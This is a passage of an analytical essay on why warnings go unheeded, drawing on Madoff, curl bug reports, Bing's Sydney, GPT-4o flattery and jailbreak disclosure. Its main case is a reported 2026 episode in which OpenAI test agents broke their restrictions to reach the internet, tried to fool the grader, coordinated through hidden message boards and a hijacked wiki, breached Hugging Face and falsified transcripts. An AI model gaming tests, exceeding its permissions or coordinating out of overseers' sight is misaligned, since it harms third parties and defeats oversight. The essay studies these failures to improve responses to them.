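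Clarke and Eddy present Markopolos as one of their Cassandras, so the coefficient ought to rank his warning highly. But Bayesian Investor's *Book review* scored the case high on the predictor, moderate on the decision makers, and low on both the warning and the critics. It concluded that the method would have given warnings about Madoff "somewhat low priority".

The reviewer expected Clarke and Eddy to dispute some of these scores, and that disagreement may be the more damaging result. If two careful readers can apply the same 24 factors to a famous case whose outcome they know and still disagree about its priority, a busy official judging an unfamiliar case is unlikely to do better.

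The reviewer also partly defends the SEC, noting that Madoff had a successful legitimate business and did not look like a typical con man, and that no outsider had found enough evidence to arrest him. But the SEC needed much less evidence to check his trades. Its staff examined Madoff's firm more than once and never confirmed with an independent party that the trades had taken place. Asking the clearing house that held the shares would have taken little effort, and the answer would not have depended on what anyone thought of Markopolos. We can't tell from Kotz's report how many equally detailed complaints about other firms were mistaken, but a check that easy would have been worth making even if a very high proportion were.

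The second half of *Warnings* applies the coefficient to current predictions, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's that AI far more capable than people could escape human control. The reviewer thought the book described his concerns fairly well but exaggerated how many experts expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. This case cannot yet test the coefficient because the outcome is unknown.

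### Reports that take no effort to write

A few recipients examine every report, so they can supply the missing count. One is the small team behind curl, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data. From 2019, the project paid rewards to people who reported security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads it, wrote that more than 15% of reports used to be genuine. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, as people submitted long, confident AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist.

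Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. With one genuine flaw in every 20 reports, the team was spending at least 30 person-hours to find each flaw, compared with about 10 before. The team ended the rewards in January 2026.

Specific technical detail in a bug report used to be good evidence that the sender had found something, because inventing it took skill and time. Language models can now invent plausible detail about a nonexistent flaw in seconds, so detail alone is much weaker evidence that a report is true. A short program that makes the software crash is still strong evidence, because the recipient can run it.

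Then the quality of the reports recovered. In the autumn of 2025 a researcher using AI tools sent curl a long list of real bugs, and by the spring of 2026 Stenberg was describing a heavy stream of reports, many of them very good, with much less junk. The proportion of false alarms can change faster than people's habits for handling them. A maintainer who learned in 2025 to delete anything that looked machine-written would have been right nearly every time, but a year later the same habit would have meant deleting reports of real vulnerabilities.

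Other reports come from people who believe that a chatbot has become conscious. In June 2025 Kashmir Hill wrote in The New York Times that journalists were hearing from people who thought ChatGPT had revealed hidden truths to them, and that the chatbot had directed some users to experts, including Yudkowsky. Accounts of "awakened" chatbots often resemble one another closely, down to words such as "spiral" and "recursion".

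Ernst Chladni took this sort of agreement between strangers as a sign that stones had fallen from the sky. But people who write about awakened chatbots have been talking to the same few programs, so their accounts are closer to copies than to independent observations, and a hundred of them are little better than one as evidence that a chatbot is conscious.

Messages with implausible claims can be good evidence of a different problem. If one includes a transcript of a chatbot telling a distressed person that it has awakened and that only they can help it, the product has a dangerous fault, whatever the sender believes. A researcher who deletes the message because its main claim is implausible also loses the record of that fault.

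## How early warnings about AI behaviour were received, 2022 to 2026

A strange message about a chatbot can contain good evidence of a fault. Microsoft received such messages on its public support forum in November 2022, when it was testing a chatbot for its Bing search engine in a few countries. One user complained that the chatbot, which called itself Sidney, had become rude, and pasted in part of the conversation. When the user threatened to report it, the chatbot replied that nobody would listen.

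Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023. Within days, users published conversations in which the chatbot, by now better known as Sydney, insulted or threatened them. It told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had explained that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited them to five questions each. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, then drew attention to the November posts and asked what Microsoft had known before the launch.

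The warning probably failed at the third stage, reaching someone able to act. Customers mostly use the forum to help one another, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone on the Bing team read the complaints. Microsoft said that Sydney was an old codename for earlier models, so the November user may have met a different version from the one Microsoft launched. But the November transcript was very similar in tone to the February ones, and similar reports from users of the same program are good evidence of how it behaves. A tester could have checked the complaints in an afternoon by arguing with the chatbot.

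### An outsider tests GPT-4

Nathan Labenz ran a company that made marketing videos with AI. In 2022 OpenAI gave him early access to GPT-4, and he asked to join the red team, a group that tries to make a model misbehave before its release. By his own account, published in November 2023, he spent about two months testing the model. The first version would help with almost any request, including one for ways to kill as many people as possible. OpenAI then gave the testers a version that was supposed to refuse such requests, and he got round its safeguards easily.

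Labenz thought the testing was too small and too loosely organised for such a capable model. OpenAI's staff would not tell him what else they were doing about safety. He consulted a few people he trusted and then approached a member of OpenAI's board, who had not tried GPT-4. OpenAI removed him from the red team for discussing the model with outsiders.

Labenz's warning reached someone with authority, which most outsiders' warnings don't, but it was only partly right. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 had much better safeguards than the one he had tested, and he later acknowledged that the company had been doing more safety work than he had known about. He had good evidence about an early version but almost none about OpenAI's plans. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in confidentiality, but keeping its plans from its testers made a mistaken alarm more likely.

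### "Slightly off"

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most people then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. That May, the company disclosed that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "slightly off".

The testers' warning was weak evidence. They were mainly uneasy about tone and style, and none of them named flattery as the problem. Suppose 1 update in 20 has a serious fault of this kind, and testers express unease before 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Their unease raises the probability of a fault from 5% to about 12%, so an executive who launched anyway would be right about seven times in eight.

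However, the evidence on the other side was weaker than it looked. OpenAI's automated tests had gone well, but none measured flattery. A small group of users had tried the new version and liked it, but people tend to like being flattered, so their approval was to be expected with or without this fault.

OpenAI considered the testers' comments but launched because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. The warning had therefore reached the people who could act on it, and they decided not to. They could have spent a few days asking the testers what felt wrong and then looking for it. OpenAI afterwards promised to block launches over such concerns even when it could not measure them precisely.

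### The weeks before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks, were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

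Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research later examined what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most were looking for a way to fool the program that graded the test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

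In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the message board to 12 May, when an agent left a note during training on an internal server that supplied software to many agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By the next day other agents were finding such notes and leaving their own. People at OpenAI came across signs of this activity at least three times before the breach.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
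|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response on record |
| 27 June | An alert showed scanning of the internal network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The server failed under heavy agent activity. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew of |

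OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to leave messages, and within a few hours more than 50 of them were using it. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

On 27 June, the on-call staff could have explained the network scan as ordinary. ExploitGym is a hacking test, so its agents might scan a network on any day, just as an Egyptian army on exercise would move troops to the Suez Canal. The scan alone was therefore weak evidence of anything unusual. The message board was much stronger evidence, because the test gave agents no reason or permission to talk to one another. OpenAI does not explain why the staff thought the run could continue.

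They also had choices besides stopping the run or letting it continue. The agents were then leaving their messages in plain text, so someone could have read a few dozen and asked what the agents were trying to do. A full analysis would have been expensive. Wijk and colleagues later spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits, and still had to leave much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. But a responder could have seen without a full analysis that the agents were sharing ways around their restrictions.

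The outage of 4 July got a quick response. The responders treated it as a security problem, repaired the server and reported the flaw to the company that makes its software. This was sensible, but it dealt with the route the agents had taken, not their tendency to look for one. The flaw was somewhat like what Barry Turner called a decoy, a well-defined problem that distracts people from a less clear danger.

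According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know at that point that the message board existed and did not understand what the agents' communication meant. Yet the responders had found the board eight days earlier, on 27 June, and another team had seen an agent using it a month before that. The information had reached OpenAI's staff but not the people who decided whether the tests could restart, so this part of the failure belongs to the third stage. It resembles the FBI's handling of the Phoenix memo, except that OpenAI's three reports concerned the same server.

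These signals are easy to overrate in hindsight. The July tests alone launched tens of thousands of agents, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other alerts its staff dealt with that summer. OpenAI also says that cheating by models is a common and long-standing problem, and that most of it consists of finding answers on public websites. Staff who had seen years of this may have regarded the message board as another example. That would be normalisation of deviance, although OpenAI does not describe it that way. The company does concede that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

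The tasks that agents discussed on the message board also gave a simple clue to their motive for cheating. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed. Anyone who noticed this could have dropped the impossible tasks, which would have removed much of the reason to cheat.

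OpenAI had another detector that was not running during the breach, much as Israel's listening devices in Egypt were off before the war of 1973. The detector was an automatic reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers of its coding tool, a second model that checks risky actions before the first one carries them out. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records tested. These experiments probably overstate how well the reviewer would have done at the time, because OpenAI already knew which records to give it and did not have to deal with its false alarms.

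### Four days to make the connection

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate unusual activity on the internal server, but they saw nothing to connect it with Hugging Face. They made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the passwords after its own breach, and that the name of OpenAI's server had turned up in its investigation.

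Each company had part of the answer, and they worked it out within a day of comparing notes. A simple index of incidents might have helped OpenAI sooner. If someone had searched its records on 17 July for cases of agents getting onto the internet, they should have found the May observation, if the team had recorded it. They might also have found that agents had used exposed Hugging Face passwords in May, although it is unclear whether anyone knew this before the later investigation.

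A faster answer would have come too late to stop the Hugging Face breach, which was over by 13 July. But agents gained control of more of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July, and if staff had made the connection on 17 July, they might have stopped the tests before that happened.

Nearly everything known about the early signals comes from OpenAI. Its admission that it could have responded sooner is fairly credible, since it gains little by saying so, but outsiders cannot tell whether its list of signals is complete. The review by Wijk and colleagues concentrated on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) quotes the policy researcher Peter Wildeford, who thinks these terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, told Nolan that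 groups like METR depend on companies for access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with those companies. METR's staff acknowledged worrying that they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions.

The two investigations also differ on how far the records can be trusted. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors and graders see. Both could be true if they concern different records, but a responder who relied on an agent's own transcript might have missed something.

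### What employees and outside researchers told OpenAI

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The New York Times saw the messages, and Business Standard carried its findings in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures as a result.

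The executives read the warning and replied to it, so it was not quite ignored. They may even have believed it. Their reply was about the schedule and did not dispute that monitoring was poor, which suggests that the warning failed at the last stage, when somebody has to act. NASA's managers were in a similar position before Challenger's last launch, when the drawbacks of delay were obvious and the danger was hard to quantify.

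The employees made a general complaint about monitoring and did not predict that agents would attack another company. A general complaint is easier to get right than a specific forecast, and staff at any large company probably complain about security from time to time, in many cases with no incident afterwards. But this complaint was easy to check, because an executive could have asked which tests had monitoring and who looked at the alerts.

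The same article describes independent security researchers who found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that could have exposed the company's code and users' ChatGPT conversations. The researchers said OpenAI disregarded their reports at first. Recipients of bug reports have good reason to be wary, as the maintainers of curl learned in 2025. But a researcher who can read a company's private messages can prove it by quoting one, and the company can check the quote in minutes without relying on the researcher's reputation.

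### A message board on a German wiki

Agents from OpenAI had also been leaving messages on the public internet. From May 2026 they used DseWiki, a German-language site for software developers that anyone could edit. It had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). During timed research tasks, the agents posted answers for one another and advice on avoiding OpenAI's restrictions.

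The moderator of a German wiki hijacked by OpenAI agents noticed the activity on 2 June, although The Next Web reports in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* that nobody noticed until late August. According to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the moderator cleaned up what looked like spam, and agents then made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time. At the peak, the moderator removed about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

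There is no report that the moderator complained to OpenAI. Treating the pages as spam was reasonable, because open wikis attract a lot of it. About half the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can type such a name into a wiki. On 19 June, an agent that had noticed pages disappearing in alphabetical order told others to look for a backup whose name began with "ZZZ". This message was better evidence of something new, because spammers don't usually discuss a moderator's habits with one another.

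Even so, it is hard to see what the moderator should have done with the warning. A volunteer on a nearly abandoned website had no particular reason to connect a flood of labour statistics with an AI company in San Francisco, and no obvious person to tell. The warning only partly passed the first stage, because the moderator saw the anomaly but not the danger. Much the same happened when fuses blew in Frank Borger's classroom while a related machine was burning patients.

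The activity came to light after the Hugging Face attack, when Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and three other researchers searched the internet for traces of AI agents. They asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website agents might be able to write to, and its list included early wikis. They found DseWiki in late August and showed their report to Reuters, which published the story on 4 September. The researchers saw much the same pages that the moderator had been deleting since June, but they also knew from the Hugging Face case that agents built message boards.

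That day Helmut Leitner, who runs the site from Graz in Austria, posted a notice that editing would now require a password. Cornelißen (2026), in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen*, notes that this ended 25 years of open editing. The agents had created some 4,584 pages in about six weeks, compared with the 2,640 that people had written since 2001.

### When did OpenAI know about the wiki?

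Two people told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks before the story came out (*Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look more widely at this kind of activity and met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in a report on that breach.

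Some evidence suggests that OpenAI knew much earlier. According to Nolan, the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had found the agents and shut them down. The edits stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July. If the researchers are right, somebody at OpenAI knew about a message board five days before the on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym run could continue. But Seetharaman and Satter say the visits came after the episode, and a test can end for many reasons. OpenAI's first statements did not say when it had learned of the activity.

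The evidence was on public websites for about two months before anyone outside OpenAI recognised it. Willison found the idea of a cover-up baffling because the evidence was public, but given that delay, keeping quiet might well have worked for longer. On 5 September, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. It argued that the AI industry had no standard for reporting such behaviour and promised to publish its own framework.

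People found more cases once they knew what to look for. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites where rogue agents had gathered. In October Wikipedia's operators announced that they too had found signs of OpenAI's agents editing pages and driving up traffic, according to WinFuture's *KI-Agenten außer Kontrolle* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that Australia's government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its national health portal in June. The government had not noticed the break-in, so it could not ask about it the way a hospital with a Therac-25 could ask the manufacturer about a patient's burns.

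### Faster responses

AI companies have sometimes reacted quickly. Microsoft restricted its chatbot ten days after launch, and OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within three days of its release. In July 2026 OpenAI took its compromised server offline on the day responders discovered how badly agents had penetrated it. By then the companies could see the problem in public complaints or in their own failing systems, and did not have to rely on anyone's warning.

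The US government reacted to a less visible danger in 2026, when it suspended access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 days after its launch because of an alleged jailbreak, an input that makes an AI model ignore its safeguards. Among the cases here, this is the clearest example of authorities acting on a report before any public disaster. Acting early does not by itself make the response a success, since a government can also act quickly on a false alarm.

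The suspension was justified if the jailbreak probably worked and gave people dangerous help they could not easily get elsewhere. An expert can check within hours whether the jailbreak works by entering the same input many times and recording how often the safeguards fail. Checking whether the help is easily available elsewhere takes longer, because someone has to compare the answers with what textbooks and other models already provide. A short suspension during these checks could be reasonable even if the report was probably wrong, provided the possible harm was severe enough, but the results would have to justify a longer one.

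### How peripheral were these observers?

Most of the people who saw these problems early were not strangers with no standing.

| Observer | Position | How far the warning got |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Microsoft's forum | Outside | Reported, but perhaps never read by anyone in charge |
| Nathan Labenz | Outside, but invited to test | Reached a board member |
| GPT-4o's testers | Chosen by OpenAI for their expertise | Considered and overruled |
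| The team that saw the message board in May | Inside OpenAI | Noticed, with no sign that it reached incident leaders |
| On-call staff on 27 June | Inside, with a say in whether to stop the run | Investigated, but the run continued |
| Employees who emailed executives | Inside, below the people they wrote to | Answered and declined |
| Security researchers | Outside, with technical skill | Disregarded at first |
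| The wiki's moderator | Outside | Noticed as spam and apparently not reported |

Only the forum users and the moderator were peripheral in every sense, and it isn't clear that anyone able to act received a warning from them. These cases therefore cannot show whether AI companies disbelieve people of low standing. Labenz and the security researchers come closest to testing this, but OpenAI had a separate complaint about Labenz's confidentiality, and nobody has compared how it treated the researchers with how it would have treated a famous company reporting the same bugs. The on-call staff received a warning rather than gave one, since the evidence came to them from a monitoring tool.

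The 2026 failures had more to do with the organisation. Some people at OpenAI saw the message board and others could have stopped the tests, but the company had no dependable way to make the second group understand why what the first group saw mattered. Giving junior staff more respect would not have fixed that, although it might have helped the two employees who wrote to executives.

The selection of cases is also badly skewed towards OpenAI, which is the subject of all but the first case and the Fable 5 suspension. This may reflect the attention the company attracts, and how much it published after the breach, more than its record compared with other developers. If it had never published a technical report, there would have been no table of early signals for anyone to criticise. An outside report to xAI that went unanswered, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October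 2026, are from the same period but concern a separate problem, which is what happens to people who try to report.

Journalists and investigators also worked backwards from failures, as historians of ignored warnings usually do. Nobody has counted the updates that felt slightly off to a tester but turned out fine, the forum complaints about chatbots that came from a misunderstanding, or the warnings that led a company to fix a model quietly before release. OpenAI could supply part of this count by listing every alert its on-call staff received in May, June and July, what they decided, and what each alert turned out to be. Without such a list, outsiders cannot tell whether the advice of 27 June was an unusual lapse or a rule of thumb that had been right many times before.

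## What it costs to report, and where AI reports can be sent

The moderator of the German wiki had no obvious person to tell about the strange pages. Other observers know where to report a danger but keep quiet because reporting might harm them. The consequences of reporting are unusually well documented for Li Wenliang, the Wuhan eye doctor, because the police reprimanded him in writing and the Chinese government later investigated the reprimand.

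### Li Wenliang

At about 5:30 pm on 30 December 2019, a colleague sent Li information about a group of patients with pneumonia. According to the inquiry's findings, which Xinhua (2020) published, Li wrote to a chat group of former medical classmates 13 minutes later. He told them that seven people linked to a seafood market had confirmed SARS and that his hospital was isolating them. He added a laboratory result marked positive for SARS coronavirus and an 11-second video of a lung scan. An hour later he wrote that doctors had confirmed a coronavirus but were still working out its type. He asked his classmates to warn their families but not to pass the message on. Screenshots soon spread online.

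Hospital managers questioned Li the next morning, and on 3 January the police summoned him and had him sign a reprimand. The reprimand was for making "untrue statements" that "seriously disrupt" social order, according to a translation by Human Rights in China. He wrote "Yes" when asked whether he could stop his illegal behaviour, and "Understood" in reply to a warning that the law would punish him if he continued. He developed a fever a week later and died of COVID-19 on 7 February, aged 34.

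The National Supervisory Commission, China's anti-corruption agency, concluded in March 2020 that the reprimand was improper and the procedure irregular. One of the officers named on the document had not been at the interview. The commission found that Li had not meant to disrupt public order and that his messages had helped draw attention to the epidemic, but it also found that he had forwarded the information without checking it and that some of it was inaccurate. The police then withdrew the reprimand, apologised to his family and disciplined two officers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China offers apology as Wuhan sees second day with no new cases*.

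The commission was right that the disease was not SARS, but the new virus was closely related to the SARS virus, so mistaking it for SARS hardly affected the advice to take precautions. China Media Project's *Reclaiming Doctor Li* (2020) criticises the inquiry for calling the police's conduct improper without examining it further. In a statement alongside the findings, the commission also accused "hostile forces" of making Li, a Communist Party member, a hero of opposition to the system.

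The authorities already knew about the outbreak when Li wrote his messages, although people often tell his story as one of officials who refused to hear about it. Three days earlier, Zhang Jixian, who ran the respiratory department at another Wuhan hospital, had reported three unexplained cases of pneumonia to her managers. They told the district's disease control centre, and the city's centre arranged tests the same day. Li's messages were a private warning to other doctors, and punishing him mainly affected doctors like them, who might otherwise have protected themselves sooner or shared what they were seeing.

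### Why unlikely dangers are the hardest to report

Many people who report a danger risk looking foolish, though few risk trouble with the police. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) examined this fear of looking foolish in ten studies with 5,342 participants. In one, 397 Americans imagined being experts who saw a 5% chance that an extremely dangerous new virus would emerge within three years. They could warn society and recommend spending $10 billion on a vaccine that would prevent all the harm. If the virus emerged and there was no vaccine, it would kill millions. If it never emerged, any money spent on the vaccine would be wasted.

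The researchers told half the participants that their names would be public and the other half that they would stay anonymous. They told everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness to warn averaged 4.56 in the named group and 5.25 in the anonymous group. The named group also worried more about blame (4.12 compared with 2.90).

The effect is moderate, since even the named participants leaned towards warning. They were also only imagining the situation. An expert with a real career to protect might fear blame more, or feel a stronger duty to speak.

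The researchers tested whether the fear depends on how likely the danger is by asking 539 Americans to imagine warning about a storm. Some were told the storm had a 1% chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99% chance of killing one million. The expected number of deaths is almost the same, but participants were more willing to give up a quarter of a month's income for anonymity when the storm was unlikely. In another of the studies, 500 AI researchers expected more criticism for warning about an unlikely but severe danger from AI than about a likely, moderate one.

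Their fear makes sense, because a warning about a danger with a 5% probability will look wrong 19 times out of 20, even if the expert judged the probability correctly. If experts gain credit when the danger appears and lose it when it does not, the gain must be 19 times the loss to offset it on average. At 50% the gain only has to equal the loss, and at 1% it must be 99 times as large.

The calculation is different for everyone else. If the imagined virus would do $1 trillion of damage, a 5% chance of it is an expected loss of $50 billion, which is five times the price of the vaccine. So the experts should speak up, even though they would probably regret it.

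Judging people on many warnings would be fairer than judging them on one, but it takes a long time. Someone who correctly gave 20 separate dangers a 5% chance each would still have a 36% chance of seeing none of them happen (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

Caviola and colleagues found that people thought better of a mistaken warner who had said from the start how unlikely the danger was. They also recommend systems that let experts warn anonymously. The recipient of an anonymous warning cannot check the reporter's record and may have no way to ask questions. These limits matter less when the report contains something the recipient can test, like Fritz Hager's instructions for reproducing the fault in the Therac-25.

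### Twelve places to send a report

Someone who decides to report a problem with an AI system then has to find somewhere to send it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 reporting systems and uses "flaw" for any condition or behaviour that lets an AI system break a safety or security policy, whether or not it has caused harm. In the table, an incident is an event that has already caused harm or broken a policy. Hazards and vulnerabilities (the usual term in computer security) are conditions that could lead to an incident.

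| System | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | Yes |
| Google (AI bug bounty) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | No |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | No |
| CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | No |
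| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | No |
| Mozilla's 0DIN | Vulnerabilities, hazards and some incidents | 9 | No |
| AI Incident Database | All three | 7 | Yes |
| AIAAIC, a public repository | All three | 9 | No |
| OECD framework | All three | 7 | No |

The public cannot yet submit reports using the OECD's framework, though some governments use it internally. The researchers looked at the forms between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

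Short forms are easier to finish, but the recipient may not learn enough to find the fault. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter reached it and where the reporter was. Most forms ask only for the model or leave the other details to a free-text box. MITRE's form, by contrast, has 53 fields, although 38 are optional.

Eight of the 12 organisations have a process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments, and nine offer a way to make a flaw public. However, the survey found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, although recipients said this was critical for deciding what to handle first. Many of the AI researchers consulted did not know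 that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

The survey compares the design of the forms, not what the organisations achieved with them, so a company could have an excellent form even if nobody there reads the answers.

### How FLARE-AI routes a report

Longpre and colleagues also built FLARE-AI, a free tool that prepares one report for several recipients. It begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool blocks the report and directs the person to specialised authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

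The other two answers determine which questions appear next. Only six fields are required, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that people and software can read. It suggests recipients based on what the reporter has entered. For a report about a particular model, it would suggest the developer and might also suggest CERT/CC or an incident database. The reporter chooses among them, and the tool sends the file through a direct connection or to an official email address. The tool keeps no copy by default, and a reporter can download the file without sending it to anyone.

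Someone who found a vulnerability in models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and wanted to report it to all three companies and CERT/CC would have to fill in at least 30 required fields on four forms, compared with six fields in FLARE-AI.

The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and had security researchers test early versions on real flaws. They have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. Sending reports widely also risks double counting, because a company might receive the same report from the reporter and two databases and take it for three independent observations. The sample report the designers published has a unique identifier, which would help recipients spot copies if the databases keep it.

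### Confidentiality agreements and an unanswered email

FLARE-AI can deliver a report but cannot make anyone answer it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that the companies' own rules are a larger obstacle, especially for jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first, gives it a set time to fix the problem, and then publishes.

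OpenAI and Anthropic run reward programmes for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, and those accepted must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers "even resolved" jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. A researcher who finds that one jailbreak works on both companies' models may therefore not be free to tell the second company. The companies also grade severity themselves, often on private scales that leave researchers no way to check a low grade.

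The companies have good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, since publishing it earlier would help people who want to misuse the model. Some details may need to stay secret even longer, because the same method might work on another company's model. But this does not justify forbidding a researcher to say, after the fix, that a serious jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix and notify governments and other affected companies.

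Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks, because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies instead on reporting buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could flag a bad answer but could not explain the method behind it. They also got no confirmation that anyone had received their complaint. They dispute Google's reason too, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google is right that a model is harder to repair than ordinary software, where a bug is usually either fixed or not, but if repairs take a long time, early reports are more useful.

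xAI excluded problems with its model's behaviour from its reward programme and asked people to email its safety team instead. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. He attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received an automated reply and nothing else.

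Someone at xAI may have read the email and fixed the problem without answering; the only public account is Barton-Cooper's. A safety inbox probably gets a lot of junk, but this report came with evidence, and an employee with access to the model could have checked it quickly. Without an answer, Barton-Cooper could not tell whether it was safe to discuss the flaw or whether he should try someone else.

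Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits may explain some of this silence, since a company that records a danger gives future plaintiffs evidence that it knew. They offer no direct evidence that xAI reasoned this way. Staying silent for this reason would be risky, because the sender keeps a copy of the email, and a court might judge a company harshly for ignoring a warning it received.

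Anthropic has shown that a more open system is possible. After the US government suspended access to Claude Fable 5, the company opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get the model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and covers only one kind of danger. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a public scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are.

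Barton-Cooper and Gleave think government pressure explains why Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks than about weapons. They may be right, but computer security also has decades of experience with disclosure, and a leaked method for getting help with a biological weapon could do damage that no later fix would undo.

### What the law requires, and whom it protects

Laws on AI incidents mostly cover what companies must report to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful "frontier" models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The office must also accept reports from the public.

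The definition of a critical incident is narrow and mostly concerns deaths, injuries or the largest catastrophes. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A rude chatbot or a flood of odd wiki pages would probably not qualify.

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines for a first report, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. The Act has separate provisions for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, will give large developers 72 hours to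 report a safety incident from 1 January 2027.

These laws differ in how they treat the person who speaks up.

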